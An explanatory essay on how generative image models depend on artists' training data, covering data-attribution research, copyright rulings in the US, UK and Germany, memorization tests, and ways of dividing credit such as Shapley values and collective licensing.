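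In *Style-Aware Generative Models*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls leave-one-out removal "the right answer to the wrong question". The *Mona Lisa* is redundant as training data, because a model could infer it from a Simpsons parody. But someone who asks how much the painting contributed usually wants to know what the model would be like if Leonardo had never painted it, in which case the parodies would not exist either. Gwern considers searching for similar images no better, because two people might think of the same *Mona Lisa* parody independently, and a similarity score would suggest that one had copied the other.

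Gwern proposes deleting a work and its descendants from the training data. A network would learn from dated artworks which ones probably influenced which, and a developer would then train a new model without, for example, the *Mona Lisa* and everything descended from it. If that removed too much of Western art, the developer could instead reduce the weight of each later work according to how closely it descends from the painting, so that direct copies would count for almost nothing and ordinary oil paintings almost fully.

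Nobody has tried this, and its results would only be as reliable as the inferred family tree. Dates can rule out a later picture as an influence on an earlier one, but they can't show whether a painter saw the work that hers resembles. For most working illustrators, the simpler test probably comes closer to answering Gwern's question. Few people have parodied Hollie Mengert, so removing her pictures and all the copies posted by clients and fans would remove most of her influence.

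Dai and Gifford also never remove several artists at once, a limitation they acknowledged in 2024. If two painters have similar styles, removing either may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. Dai told Yavuz that if every artist withdrew, "obviously the model wouldn't exist". He also found it ironic that, if one regards training as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

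These experiments also used far less data than commercial models do. The largest training set had 162,770 images, less than one ten-thousandth of the number in Stable Diffusion's first round of training. Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution is practically impossible for current diffusion models. The trend makes this plausible for pictures that a model generates without a prompt, but a prompt can direct the model toward a small part of its training set. Their tests with text prompts used celebrity faces, and the radius still shrank as the training set grew from 712 to 162,770 images.

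The experiments did not include prompts with artists' names, where dependence is most likely. If Thomas Jones's name appears only in captions to his own paintings, a model trained without those captioned paintings could not connect his name with his style, so a request for that style should produce a different picture than it would from a model trained on them. The experiments' four measures of difference compare pixels, perceptual features or content, and none was designed for style. A change in brushwork alone might therefore produce only a small radius.

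Models fine-tuned on a few dozen pictures, such as Kalu's, are a different case because that set is much closer in size to the small collection that contained Campin than to the large one that contained Jones.

Dai and Gifford point out that a developer with an ensemble could keep generating pictures until one had a radius small enough to guarantee that it was unattributable. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs are not derivative. Melcher objects that this presents an untraceable model as "a compliance achievement". Even with the guarantee, a near-copy of a much-duplicated photograph could pass as unattributable if the developer treated each file as a separate unit.

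### Tracing a picture to a group of images

Dai and Gifford leave open that some tracing may work, noting that researchers usually test tracing methods by removing large groups of influential images, which can change a picture even when removing any single image does not.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, worked backward from the generated picture. They made the model forget its own picture and looked at which training images it forgot along with it. To do this, they adjusted the weights to increase the model's error on the generated picture, with a penalty for damaging the rest of what it had learned. They changed only the weights that compute keys and values in cross-attention. Each training image then got a score:

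score = error after forgetting − error before forgetting

A high score means that unlearning the generated picture made the model worse at representing that training image, so the two images probably rely on some of the same weights.

The researchers tested the scores on a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-scoring images from the training set, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how much its error on the picture rose. Removing the top 500 images, less than half a percent of the set, raised the error by 0.0056, compared with 0.0035 for 500 random images. Removing the top 4,000 raised it by 0.0098, compared with 0.0035 for 4,000 random images.

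This could give an artist a ranked list of the training images that probably mattered most to a generated picture. Finding her work on the list would not prove that the model needed it to produce the picture. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring images one at a time can miss their combined effect.

Their method did especially well with models fine-tuned on an artist's style. It found the few pictures used for fine-tuning among 100,000 others much more reliably than methods based on resemblance, which sometimes matched the subject instead of the style. Mengert's work was also used to fine-tune a model, but nobody needed to trace it because it carried her name.

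The method is slow because it has to run the model several times on every training image to trace one picture. An improved version still took two hours to search 100,000 images, a long time for a picture that companies typically charge five to ten cents to generate. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, therefore trained a search program to predict the slow method's rankings. It takes a few seconds and works on Stable Diffusion, where it predicted those rankings better than the alternatives. But checking its answers by retraining was feasible only on the smaller model, so the Stable Diffusion results measure how well the fast method imitates the slow one, not whether the slow one is right.

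An artist may care more about her whole body of work than about single images. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, developed a method for tracing an output to a whole body of work and tested it on styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles, then trained 16 more versions, each without one style. They compared how well the versions accounted for 320 pictures to find which style's absence mattered most to each.

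GUDA estimates the same answer without the 16 extra training runs. It trains the finished model further to respond to descriptions of one style as if they described another style with the same subject. The worse the altered model then fits a picture, the more GUDA attributes that picture to the removed style. The table shows how often each method picked the same top source as the retrained models. The second column comes from a simpler test with ten classes of small photographs, such as airplanes and cats.

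| Method | Art styles | Object classes |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 72.7% |
| Resemblance | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| Unlearning the generated picture | 4.7% | not tested |
| Guessing | 6.3% | 10% |

The unlearning method from Wang's team did worse than guessing here, but they designed it to score single images. GUDA needed about two hours for the object classes, while retraining took 208. An artist could use GUDA to estimate which of several named styles contributed most, but for art its answer was wrong more than half the time.

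Even the retrained versions are an imperfect standard, because they all started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a lot of art. Leaving a style out of the fine-tuning did not remove everything the model had learned about it.

### Tracing a style apart from its subject

Mengert has an interest in the style of the princess picture from Kalu's model, but the princess and the forest came mostly from other people's pictures. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to trace one concept in a picture at a time. Its example is a pencil drawing of the Pokémon character Pikachu. The character's owners would want to find the pictures from which the model learned to draw Pikachu, but an ordinary tracing method tends to return other pencil drawings.

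The method first estimates how each training image changes the model's weights. It then works out which change to the weights would strengthen a concept, such as Pikachu, by comparing the model's predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The training images whose effect on the weights best matches that change get the highest scores. For a cat in the style of graffiti art, the method found cats when tracing the subject and graffiti when tracing the style.

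A simpler experiment shows why tracing is hard. Park and colleagues trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles, which were not in its training data. Two older methods always traced these to triangles and never to anything red. When used to trace shape, Concept-TRAK found images with the right shape 80 percent of the time, and when used to trace color, it found images with the right color 90 percent of the time.

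This experiment counted a result as correct if the training image had the right shape or color. It therefore tested whether the method finds the right kind of picture, but not whether the output depended on the pictures it found. In a stricter test, the researchers taught Stable Diffusion a new concept from a few pictures and then looked for those pictures among 100,000 others. The method found 95.5 percent of them in a sample of 48 cases, though the researchers caution that such a test provides little evidence about training on a very large set.

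Concept-TRAK could show an illustrator which training pictures are most closely connected with a model's version of her style. If she has many imitators, their pictures might rank alongside or above hers, and the method would not show who had the style first.

### Models with a separate part for each artist

Melcher argues that a finished model no longer contains the information about which images produced which output, so any useful record has to exist before training, for example as a signed list of what a company licensed and what it took. Dai and Gifford's results support him for single images in large collections. His claim is too strong for groups of images, because the unlearning methods can recover some information about them.

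Murata and colleagues, the Sony team that pointed out the problem with shrunken ensembles, designed a model that keeps its sources separate from the start. They leave a base model unchanged and train a small add-on for each source, such as one artist's portfolio, on that source alone. For each prompt, a rule fixed in advance decides how much of each add-on to use:

combined weights = base weights + Σ wₛ × add-onₛ

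Here wₛ is the share given to source s. Each source scores how relevant the prompt is to its own data, and the rule turns the scores into shares.

To remove an artist, the developer deletes her add-on and scores, and the rule recalculates the other artists' shares. The result is the same model the developer would have built without her. The researchers tried 72 removals with each of seven rules, and the pictures matched exactly every time. This method would fail if the developer had trained the rule on everyone's data, because the rule would still carry traces of the removed artist.

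Tests of the design on SDXL used four invented artists and five invented characters. Removing a character's add-on made that character disappear from the pictures. When an artist was removed, another artist who covered the same subject usually took over. Removing a source unrelated to the prompt changed the picture at most about a seventh as much as changing the starting noise did.

Then they added a near-duplicate of one of the characters. Removing either version alone left the character in the pictures, but removing both made it disappear. A test that removes one source at a time would have missed that the pictures depended on having at least one of the two versions. The design reveals such redundancy because a developer can remove any combination of sources without retraining. How to divide credit between near-duplicates is a separate question.

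The developer can also change the rule so that a picture relies mainly on one of two similar artists, or on both. The developer therefore partly decides how much an output depends on an artist, so an artist would need to know the rule as well as the result.

An artist who contributed her portfolio to such a system could find out exactly which pictures depended on it and could withdraw it completely. She could do neither for work used to train the base model. If SDXL had already learned something of Mengert's style from its original training set, deleting her add-on would not remove it. Murata and colleagues have not yet tried the design with real artists, and they say the natural next step is to use the portfolios of artists who consent.

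## How have courts and regulators used the two descriptions?

An artist who sues over a generated picture has to prove copying, but not that the model needed her work to make the picture. Courts usually infer copying from the defendant's access to the work and the similarity of the result, as the judge did with George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Access is easy to show when a company trained its model on the work, so much of the argument is about what the model copied and whether the law protects it.

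### Works and styles

In the United States, copyright protects the original expression in a particular work, such as a drawing or a song, but not ideas, methods or concepts. Judges usually treat a style that many artists share as an idea. Sobel cites a 2020 case in which a federal court in Michigan rejected a plaintiff's claim to own the anime style. If a model learns only style, as AI companies often argue, its outputs copy nothing that anyone owns.

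Sobel thinks this argument is too quick, because people also use the word "style" for particular combinations of choices that the law can protect. A well-known example is Saul Steinberg's 1976 New Yorker cover, in which a few blocks of Manhattan fill the foreground and the rest of the world shrinks behind them. In 1987 a New York judge ruled that a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Steinberg's copyright, and treated style as one ingredient of expression. The poster also copied details such as some of the buildings, so the case doesn't show that similar style alone would have been enough for infringement.

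The usual test for infringement is whether two works are substantially similar. The federal appeals court for the western states, where many AI companies are based, divides this test into an objective comparison and the response of an ordinary observer. Sobel argues that courts can hardly apply both parts to pictures, because judges have to break an image into its elements, which they often say they cannot do, and also judge its overall look by intuition.

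Hollie Mengert's colors and brush textures probably belong to nobody individually, but together they might be protected expression. An ordinary viewer might find that the pictures from Ogbogu Kalu's model have the same overall look as hers, though their compositions differ. Sobel adds that courts regularly consider several of a plaintiff's works together, so a judge might not have to compare a generated picture with one illustration at a time. He describes the law without defending it and acknowledges powerful arguments for narrower protection.

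In a 2024 report on digital replicas, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal right against unauthorized imitations of a person's voice or appearance but declined to extend it to artistic style.

### Teaching children to write

Training involves copying works onto a computer, so in the United States AI companies rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

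In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer and uses books to create something different. The plaintiffs also feared that Claude would flood the market with rival books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching children to write well would lead to more competing books.

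Alsup therefore used the learner description both to justify the purpose of the training and to dismiss the harm from competition. For the sake of the ruling, he also assumed that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books, as the authors' expert had argued, and that they could recite the books almost word for word. He still ruled for Anthropic on training because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. If it had, he wrote, they would have had a different case.

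Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works in very little time. He objected to the scale of the competition, regardless of how similar the two kinds of learning were. He still ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had offered almost no evidence that such competition had hurt their sales.

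Meta had also argued that its models learned only statistical relationships between words, not the authors' expression. Chhabria replied that word choice, word order and syntax are how writers express themselves. If he is right, a company cannot prove that it used no protected expression just by showing that its model learned patterns.

The Copyright Office had already rejected the comparison with human learning in its May 2025 report on training. It said that fair use doesn't excuse every copy a person makes in order to learn, so a student can't simply photocopy a whole textbook to study it. The Office added that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read or see, whereas training starts from perfect copies that a computer can analyze almost instantly. This second argument doesn't address what the weights keep after training.

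The Office was more original about markets. It argued that a model could harm an artist by flooding the market with pictures in her style, even if none of them was close to any of hers. Chhabria accepted a similar theory of market dilution in principle. Lemley and Cooper reply that the theory is flatly contrary to existing cases, because losses to lawful competition don't make a use unfair. If courts adopt the theory, imitating a style could count against a company in a fair use case even though nobody owns the style.

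*Bartz* ended in a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. Alsup had ruled that downloading and keeping them was not fair use. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren in that case. Lemley and Cooper noted in 2026 that only trial courts had ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use.

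The first appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a rival search program on Westlaw headnotes, Thomson Reuters's short summaries of points of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit held that the headnotes are copyrightable and upheld the ruling against Ross.

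Neither description played much part in the dispute. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's program was not generative. It answered questions by finding existing court opinions, so nobody needed to decide whether it had learned the style of the headnotes or stored their text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test the judges' reasoning in such cases soon. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues for applying that reasoning to generative AI on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The ruling shows that a company can lose over the copies it makes for training, whether or not the finished model contains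 any.

### Compressed copies in court

The compressor description matters most in disputes about the finished model. If Stable Diffusion contains copies of its training pictures, Stability AI makes new copies of those pictures every time it copies or distributes the model, even if nobody uses it.

This was the artists' theory in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Judge William Orrick rejected their first attempt in 2023, but in August 2024 he let an amended version go forward that added research on extraction and Emad Mostaque's claims about compression. Orrick did not think it mattered at that stage that the program might store the works as mathematical representations. But he did not find that Stable Diffusion contains copies, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. According to Lemley and Cooper, no U.S. court had decided by the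 summer of 2026 whether a model can be a copy of its training works.

American courts have been less receptive to the claim that every output derives from the training works. The law gives authors control over derivative works, such as translations and film versions. But judges generally require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, and a typical output of a generative model isn't that similar to any one work. Courts dismissed such claims against OpenAI in 2024 and against the music generator company Uncharted Labs in May 2026. In 2023 Chhabria called the related claim that Meta's models are derivative works "nonsensical". An artist may therefore have no claim to a model's ordinary outputs, even if the model could not have been as good without work like hers.

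In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model contains the works it was trained on, and reached opposite conclusions. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI used the learner description in its defense, arguing that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set. The court held that the lyrics were in the model, even if only as probabilities, because ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple prompts and they were too long and distinctive for this to be a coincidence. It also ruled that the European exception for text and data mining, which permits copying in order to analyze data, did not cover lyrics that stay in the model. OpenAI has appealed.

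A week before the Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making Stable Diffusion available there. The judge ruled that a model that has never stored a work is not a copy of it. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned during training, much as the companies do. The judgment includes the technical explanation that "a single training image has only a limited impact" on the weights, which fits Dai and Gifford's later results on removing single images.

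Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain, and that this was enough to make the model an infringing copy. It did not argue that the weights held its photographs, so the court had no reason to test whether the model could reproduce particular Getty pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the case that Getty was due to put to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The Court of Appeal could rule for Getty without adopting the compressor description.

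The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because the Munich judges had evidence that a language model could reproduce particular texts, while the London judge had no comparable evidence about particular photographs.

The German court was applying European Union law, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the question for all member states. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, probably won't do so. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot reuses them in its answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3, advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on the articles. Szpunar discusses those questions anyway and concludes that training involves reproducing works,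 but he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. The judges don't have to follow his advice.

### A functional test

Lemley and Cooper propose a way to decide when a model contains a copy. Under the U.S. Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A model can contain a copy despite the strange format of its weights. The harder problem is that a model may give a different output each time.

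To deal with this, they consider how much a user has to supply to get the work back. A user can retrieve a novel from a computer with just a file name. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if the user types in the whole play, so nobody would say that Word contains it. They regard a JPEG as a partial copy because it gives back the same imperfect picture every time.

They conclude that a model most likely contains a copy of a work, in the legal sense, if and only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains the first *Harry Potter* book, which is easy to extract, but not *Sandman Slim*, another book in its training set, because thousands of attempts have failed to extract any significant part.

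The doubtful cases are works that a model reproduces perhaps once in a thousand tries. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably contains no copy of these works. It didn't store the other 999 outputs in advance, so it seems odd to say that it stored the one that happens to match. They compare such a model to a set of ingredients that becomes a copy only in the right combination.

Information theory suggests a different answer. Picking one output in a thousand takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). The language model Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to two to three bits per token, and at that rate a 50-token passage takes 100 to 150 bits. Someone who gets the passage after a thousand tries has supplied only a small part of the information in it, and most of the rest came from the weights. Lemley and Cooper concede part of this point, noting that each of the other 999 outputs might be 100,000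 times less likely than the memorized one, which makes it less clear that the memorized text isn't a copy.

The test also depends on how good extraction methods are. If a researcher finds a better way to extract a book, a model may become a copy under the test even though its weights haven't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence. They say memorized works are in a model whether or not anyone can extract them, so their test is about what the law is likely to recognize.

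In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) take the broader view that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. They refine Ted Chiang's JPEG comparison, noting that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". A proposal by the law professor Edward Lee, published in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models' memorization* (2025), would require plaintiffs to prove memorization of a specific work by showing an infringing output.

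Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, doubt that extraction proves the model contains the work. They compare extraction to reconstructing what someone saw from a brain scan, where the brain signals carry information about the picture but a separate program has to turn them into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model itself produces the text, and that careful experiments rule out the prompt as the source. Their reply is convincing when a prompt of a few words yields hundreds of pages.

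Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, but the test doesn't always favor his former clients. Under it, a company that publishes its weights, as Meta and Stability AI have, could infringe copyright each time it distributes the model, and a court could order the model destroyed. A company that keeps its weights private makes fewer copies and risks less, a difference that Lemley and Cooper think makes little sense as policy. A company could still argue that a copy inside a model is fair use, or that it is too trivial to matter if users can't extract it. Lemley and Cooper would prefer infringement to depend only on a model's outputs.

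### The test applied to two pictures

Lemley and Cooper developed their test for text, but it can also be tried on images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The training set included a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. When Carlini's team prompted the model with her name, it produced almost the same photograph with a little added noise.

By the team's standard of at least 10 matching pictures in 500, a user would get a match in about 50 tries or fewer on average. Someone who finds starting noise that works can share it, and others can use it to get the portrait every time. Choosing one starting point out of 50 takes less than six bits, and typing the name adds perhaps a hundred more. Ho's diffusion model needed about 5,400 bits for a good copy of even a thumbnail. Nearly all the information in the portrait must therefore have come from the weights, so under the test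 Stable Diffusion contains a copy of it.

The model reproduced hardly any of the other images whose captions Carlini's team tried, so almost any of them can serve as an example of an unmemorized picture. Suppose the example is a landscape by a living painter. Stability AI used it in training, but 500 attempts with its caption did not reproduce it. Under the test, the model does not contain a copy, so the painter could not object to the model's distribution on that ground. She could still sue over the copy that Stability AI made for training, or over any output that came too close to her painting. This conclusion is less secure than the one on *Sandman Slim*, because 500 attempts is a small number and another prompt might work.

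The answer could also change with the next release, as it probably did for many pictures between versions 1.4 and 2.0.

Applying the test to pictures raises a problem that Lemley and Cooper don't address. Users of Kalu's model can get Mengert's overall look with almost no effort, although nobody has shown that the model can reproduce any of her 32 illustrations. If anyone may use a style, it doesn't matter how easily the model produces it. But if Sobel is right that the law can protect a combination of choices that runs through several works, the model may readily produce protected expression without containing a copy of any single picture.

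## Who deserves credit under each description?

Copyright covers only some of the ways one person can profit from another's work, so an artist who would lose in court may still have a fair claim to credit or payment. People often judge such claims by what they think the model does. Those who think it learns see the artists as influences who deserve acknowledgment at most, while those who think it compresses see them as suppliers whom the developer should have asked and paid.

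### From what a model does to what it owes

The marketing writer Seth Godin takes the learner's side in his blog post *Patterns, culture and theft* (2023). He argues that if an art student studies all of Picasso's 10,000 paintings and then paints something clearly based on them, we call it the advancement of culture. Judge Alsup reasoned similarly in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He accepted that readers may have to pay to get a book, but thought it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes this passage in order to attack it.

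This rule suits readers partly because each of them writes so little. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, warn that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once programs can generate very cheap substitutes. In a 2023 survey of more than 1,000 artists, cited in *Unlocking Fair Use in the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024), 78 percent expected AI imitation to affect their job security, and 94 percent expected it to affect that of newer artists. These are fears, not measured losses. Any loss would come from the price and speed of the imitations, so it would be the same whether the program had learned the style or stored it.

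Even if models learn exactly as people do, it doesn't follow that artists should get nothing, because a society can choose to pay people for lawful uses of their work. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, notes that the Canadian government ensures writers are paid for some uses that count as fair dealing, Canada's equivalent of fair use. For example, Canada's Public Lending Right program pays authors whose books are in public libraries. Public Knowledge's *Piracy vs. Fair Use* likewise treats payment for creators as a legitimate policy question, separate from whether anyone broke the law.

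The argument that artists should be paid because a model compresses their work has a different gap. Suppose each of the 1,000 coin flips in the earlier example came from a different person. The five bits that record the coin's bias are then a compressed summary of all 1,000 contributions. If someone who flipped heads withdraws, the estimated bias changes from 0.9 to about 0.8999, and the five bits stay the same. The summary therefore depends on the group but not on any one contributor.

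A model that has memorized a portrait and can produce a near-copy clearly depends on that portrait, so describing the model as compression supports crediting the portrait's artist. Most works in the training data matter only in combination, which makes it hard to decide how to share credit among the people who made them.

### How wording moves credit

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a generative model, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the picture. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist whose code Obvious seems to have reused, got none of it. In its publicity, Obvious said that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art".

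Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether such language affects how people assign credit. Participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a story about a picture made in a similar way. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it violated copyright and led to a fine. The participants divided responsibility, and $400,000 in rewards or fines, among the "artist" who used the program, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the "crowd" whose work supplied the training images.

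The main experiment had about 320 participants, judging by its statistics. One group read that the AI was a tool in the artist's hands, and the other read that it was an artist itself. People who read about an AI artist gave less money to the human artist and more to the technologist. The crowd's share did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups gave the most money to the human artist, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

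In an earlier experiment, participants who saw the AI as more humanlike also held the crowd (the people who made the training pictures) more responsible, which suggested that wording might help the crowd. When the researchers varied the wording, the effect on the crowd was too weak to be reliable. The learner description resembles the version with an AI artist, so it may shift credit from users to developers without doing much for the crowd. But no participant read that the program stores or compresses pictures, and that description might have increased the crowd's share.

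The closest later studies address related questions rather than repeating this experiment. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one in which people who saw more agency in a maker, human or artificial, were more willing to call it an author, which fits the 2020 result. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024), a study of 432 people, is less consistent with that result. According to the summary in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), participants were most likely to attribute authorship and copyright to the program's users and to the artists whose work had trained it. Those artists correspond to the crowd that came last in 2020. The change could be due to the studies' different questions or to the two years of argument about training data that the public had heard by 2024.

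*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good text if the language model had been fine-tuned on the users' own earlier writing. People therefore seem willing to credit someone for past work that shaped a model, at least when that person also uses the model.

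Epstein and colleagues warn that they measured people's opinions about who deserves credit, which do not settle who does. Opinion polls are a poor guide to that question if a change of wording can move money from one person to another while the facts stay the same.

### Credit in degrees

The philosophers Donal Khosrowi, Finola Finn and Elinor Clark offer a more systematic approach, which they call collective-centered creation. In *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* (2024), they argue that it is misleading to look for the one creator of a generated picture. The user, the developer, the makers of the training data and even the program may all have contributed, and each has a stronger or weaker claim depending on several features of the contribution:

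- **Relevance and non-redundancy:** how different the output would have been without it.
- **Control:** how precisely and reliably the contributor could make the output one way and not another, whether or not the contributor intended to.
- **Originality:** whether the contribution was new and particular to the contributor.

They also consider time and effort, leadership, independence and directness. Directness affects how much the others count. A friend who lends a painter a free studio may be indispensable but has little claim to any particular painting because the help didn't shape it.

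Khosrowi, Finn and Clark give the example of Jake, who types "cat on a mat" into Stable Diffusion and takes one of the four pictures it offers. He would have been happy with many other cats, so he had little control over the picture, like someone choosing one in a gallery. They conclude that the program has a better claim to credit than he does. Readers who reject the idea that a program can deserve credit, as many will, can still use the criteria to compare the human contributors.

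Two other examples concern training data. Jimmy has posted 27 pictures of his cat, and removing them from the training data would make no recognizable difference to any generated cat. Jamal is a digital artist who spent years developing a distinctive style that a model can now imitate. The model could not produce that style without his pictures in its training set, and if he had used warmer colors, the imitations would have been warmer too. He therefore scores highly on relevance and control. Because his contribution is indirect, Khosrowi and colleagues regard him as a distant co-creator, but they think he may still be entitled to credit or to be asked for his consent.

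Jamal's claim is equally strong whether the model learned his style or stored it, because the criteria depend on what would have happened without him. For the same reason, his claim weakens as more people imitate him. If hundreds of people publish pictures in his style, a later model can learn the style from them, and removing Jamal's own pictures will change little.

Most artists are closer to Jimmy's position than to Jamal's. Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that removing any one artist's work from a large collection usually changes a picture very little, so each artist gets almost no credit under the redundancy criterion. No single criterion is decisive in the framework, and an illustrator would still get some recognition for effort and originality, but those count for less when a contribution is indirect. Khosrowi and colleagues say that the makers of training data are highly relevant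 when taken together. They don't explain how to turn that collective claim into individual shares, and they say their framework is not a practical recipe for doing so.

### Three artists with one style

A small example shows why removing one artist at a time is a bad way to divide credit. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe all paint in the same style, and that a model can produce the style if it trains on the work of any one of them. Let the value of a group be 1 if its work is enough for the model to produce the style and 0 if it isn't. Leave-one-out removal gives Ana

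value of all three − value of Ben and Chloe = 1 − 1 = 0.

Ben and Chloe also get 0, so nobody receives any credit for a style that the model could not have produced without them.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide what a group achieves. Suppose the artists join the training set one at a time, and each is credited with the value they add on joining. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order. Three artists can join in six orders. The first to join always adds 1, and the others add 0. Each artist joins first in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6, or one third.

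The general formula for artist i is

Shapley value = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of artists, v is the value of a group, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out artist i. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Here the only group to which Ana adds anything is the empty one, so her share is 0! × 2! ÷ 3! = 1/3.

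| What the model needs | Leave-one-out credit for each artist | Shapley value for each artist |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two of the three | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 |

Leave-one-out credit adds up to 0 in two of these cases and to 3 in the other, although there is only one style to divide. Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole group, and they can differ from person to person. If the model needs 200 pictures in the style, and Ana has 200 while Ben and Chloe have 100 each, Ana gets two thirds of the credit and the others get one sixth each. Leave-one-out credit would still be 0 for all three, because the model could learn the style without any one of them.

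Murata and colleagues had the same problem with their separate add-ons. When they removed one of two near-duplicate characters, the model's error on a picture of that character rose less than half as much as when they removed both. They also calculated Shapley values for pairs of invented artists who covered the same subject. The two artists received the same credit on average when the rule weighted them equally, but the credit moved to the more relevant artist when the rule favored that artist. A company could use such a method to pay contributors, but its choice of rule would determine whom it paid.

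The calculation also becomes enormous with many artists. Three artists can form only eight groups, but Yavuz reports that one of Dai and Gifford's models was trained on work by 744 artists. The number of groups those artists could form has 224 digits. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but each step of each order needs its own version of the model.

An equal split of credit among artists who share a style isn't always fair. If Ana invented the style and Ben and Chloe learned it from her, each still gets a third. If Ana publishes half her work under another name, the calculation counts her as two artists and gives her two of four shares. The formula can't determine who counts as an artist or whether the originator should get more, so someone has to decide.

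### Bargaining together

The example leaves out the developer, without whom there would be no model. Suppose the developer joins the three artists, and a model needs the developer and at least one artist. The developer then completes the set needed for a model unless it arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 3/4, and the artists share the remaining 1/4, or 1/12 each. With 1,000 interchangeable artists, the developer would get 1,000/1,001. The more easily artists can replace one another, the less credit they get, even as a group.

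If the three artists instead form a society that licenses all their work or none of it, only two parties remain, and the model needs both. Each party gets 1/2, so each artist's share doubles to 1/6. This is a strong argument for collective licensing, in which one organization sells permission to use many people's work and divides the income. Collecting societies have long done this for music, partly because no radio station could negotiate with every songwriter. Artists have another reason to license training data collectively, which is that the developer can do without any one of them, so an artist negotiating alone has almost no bargaining power.

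The figure of one half holds only if the society can withhold everything the model needs, and a real society couldn't. Ren and colleagues' experiment suggests that a developer could train mostly on photographs and add styles from a few paintings. The developer can also use art that is out of copyright. A society of illustrators would have the most leverage over recent styles that only its members practice. If it controlled every alternative, competition authorities might object to it as a monopoly.

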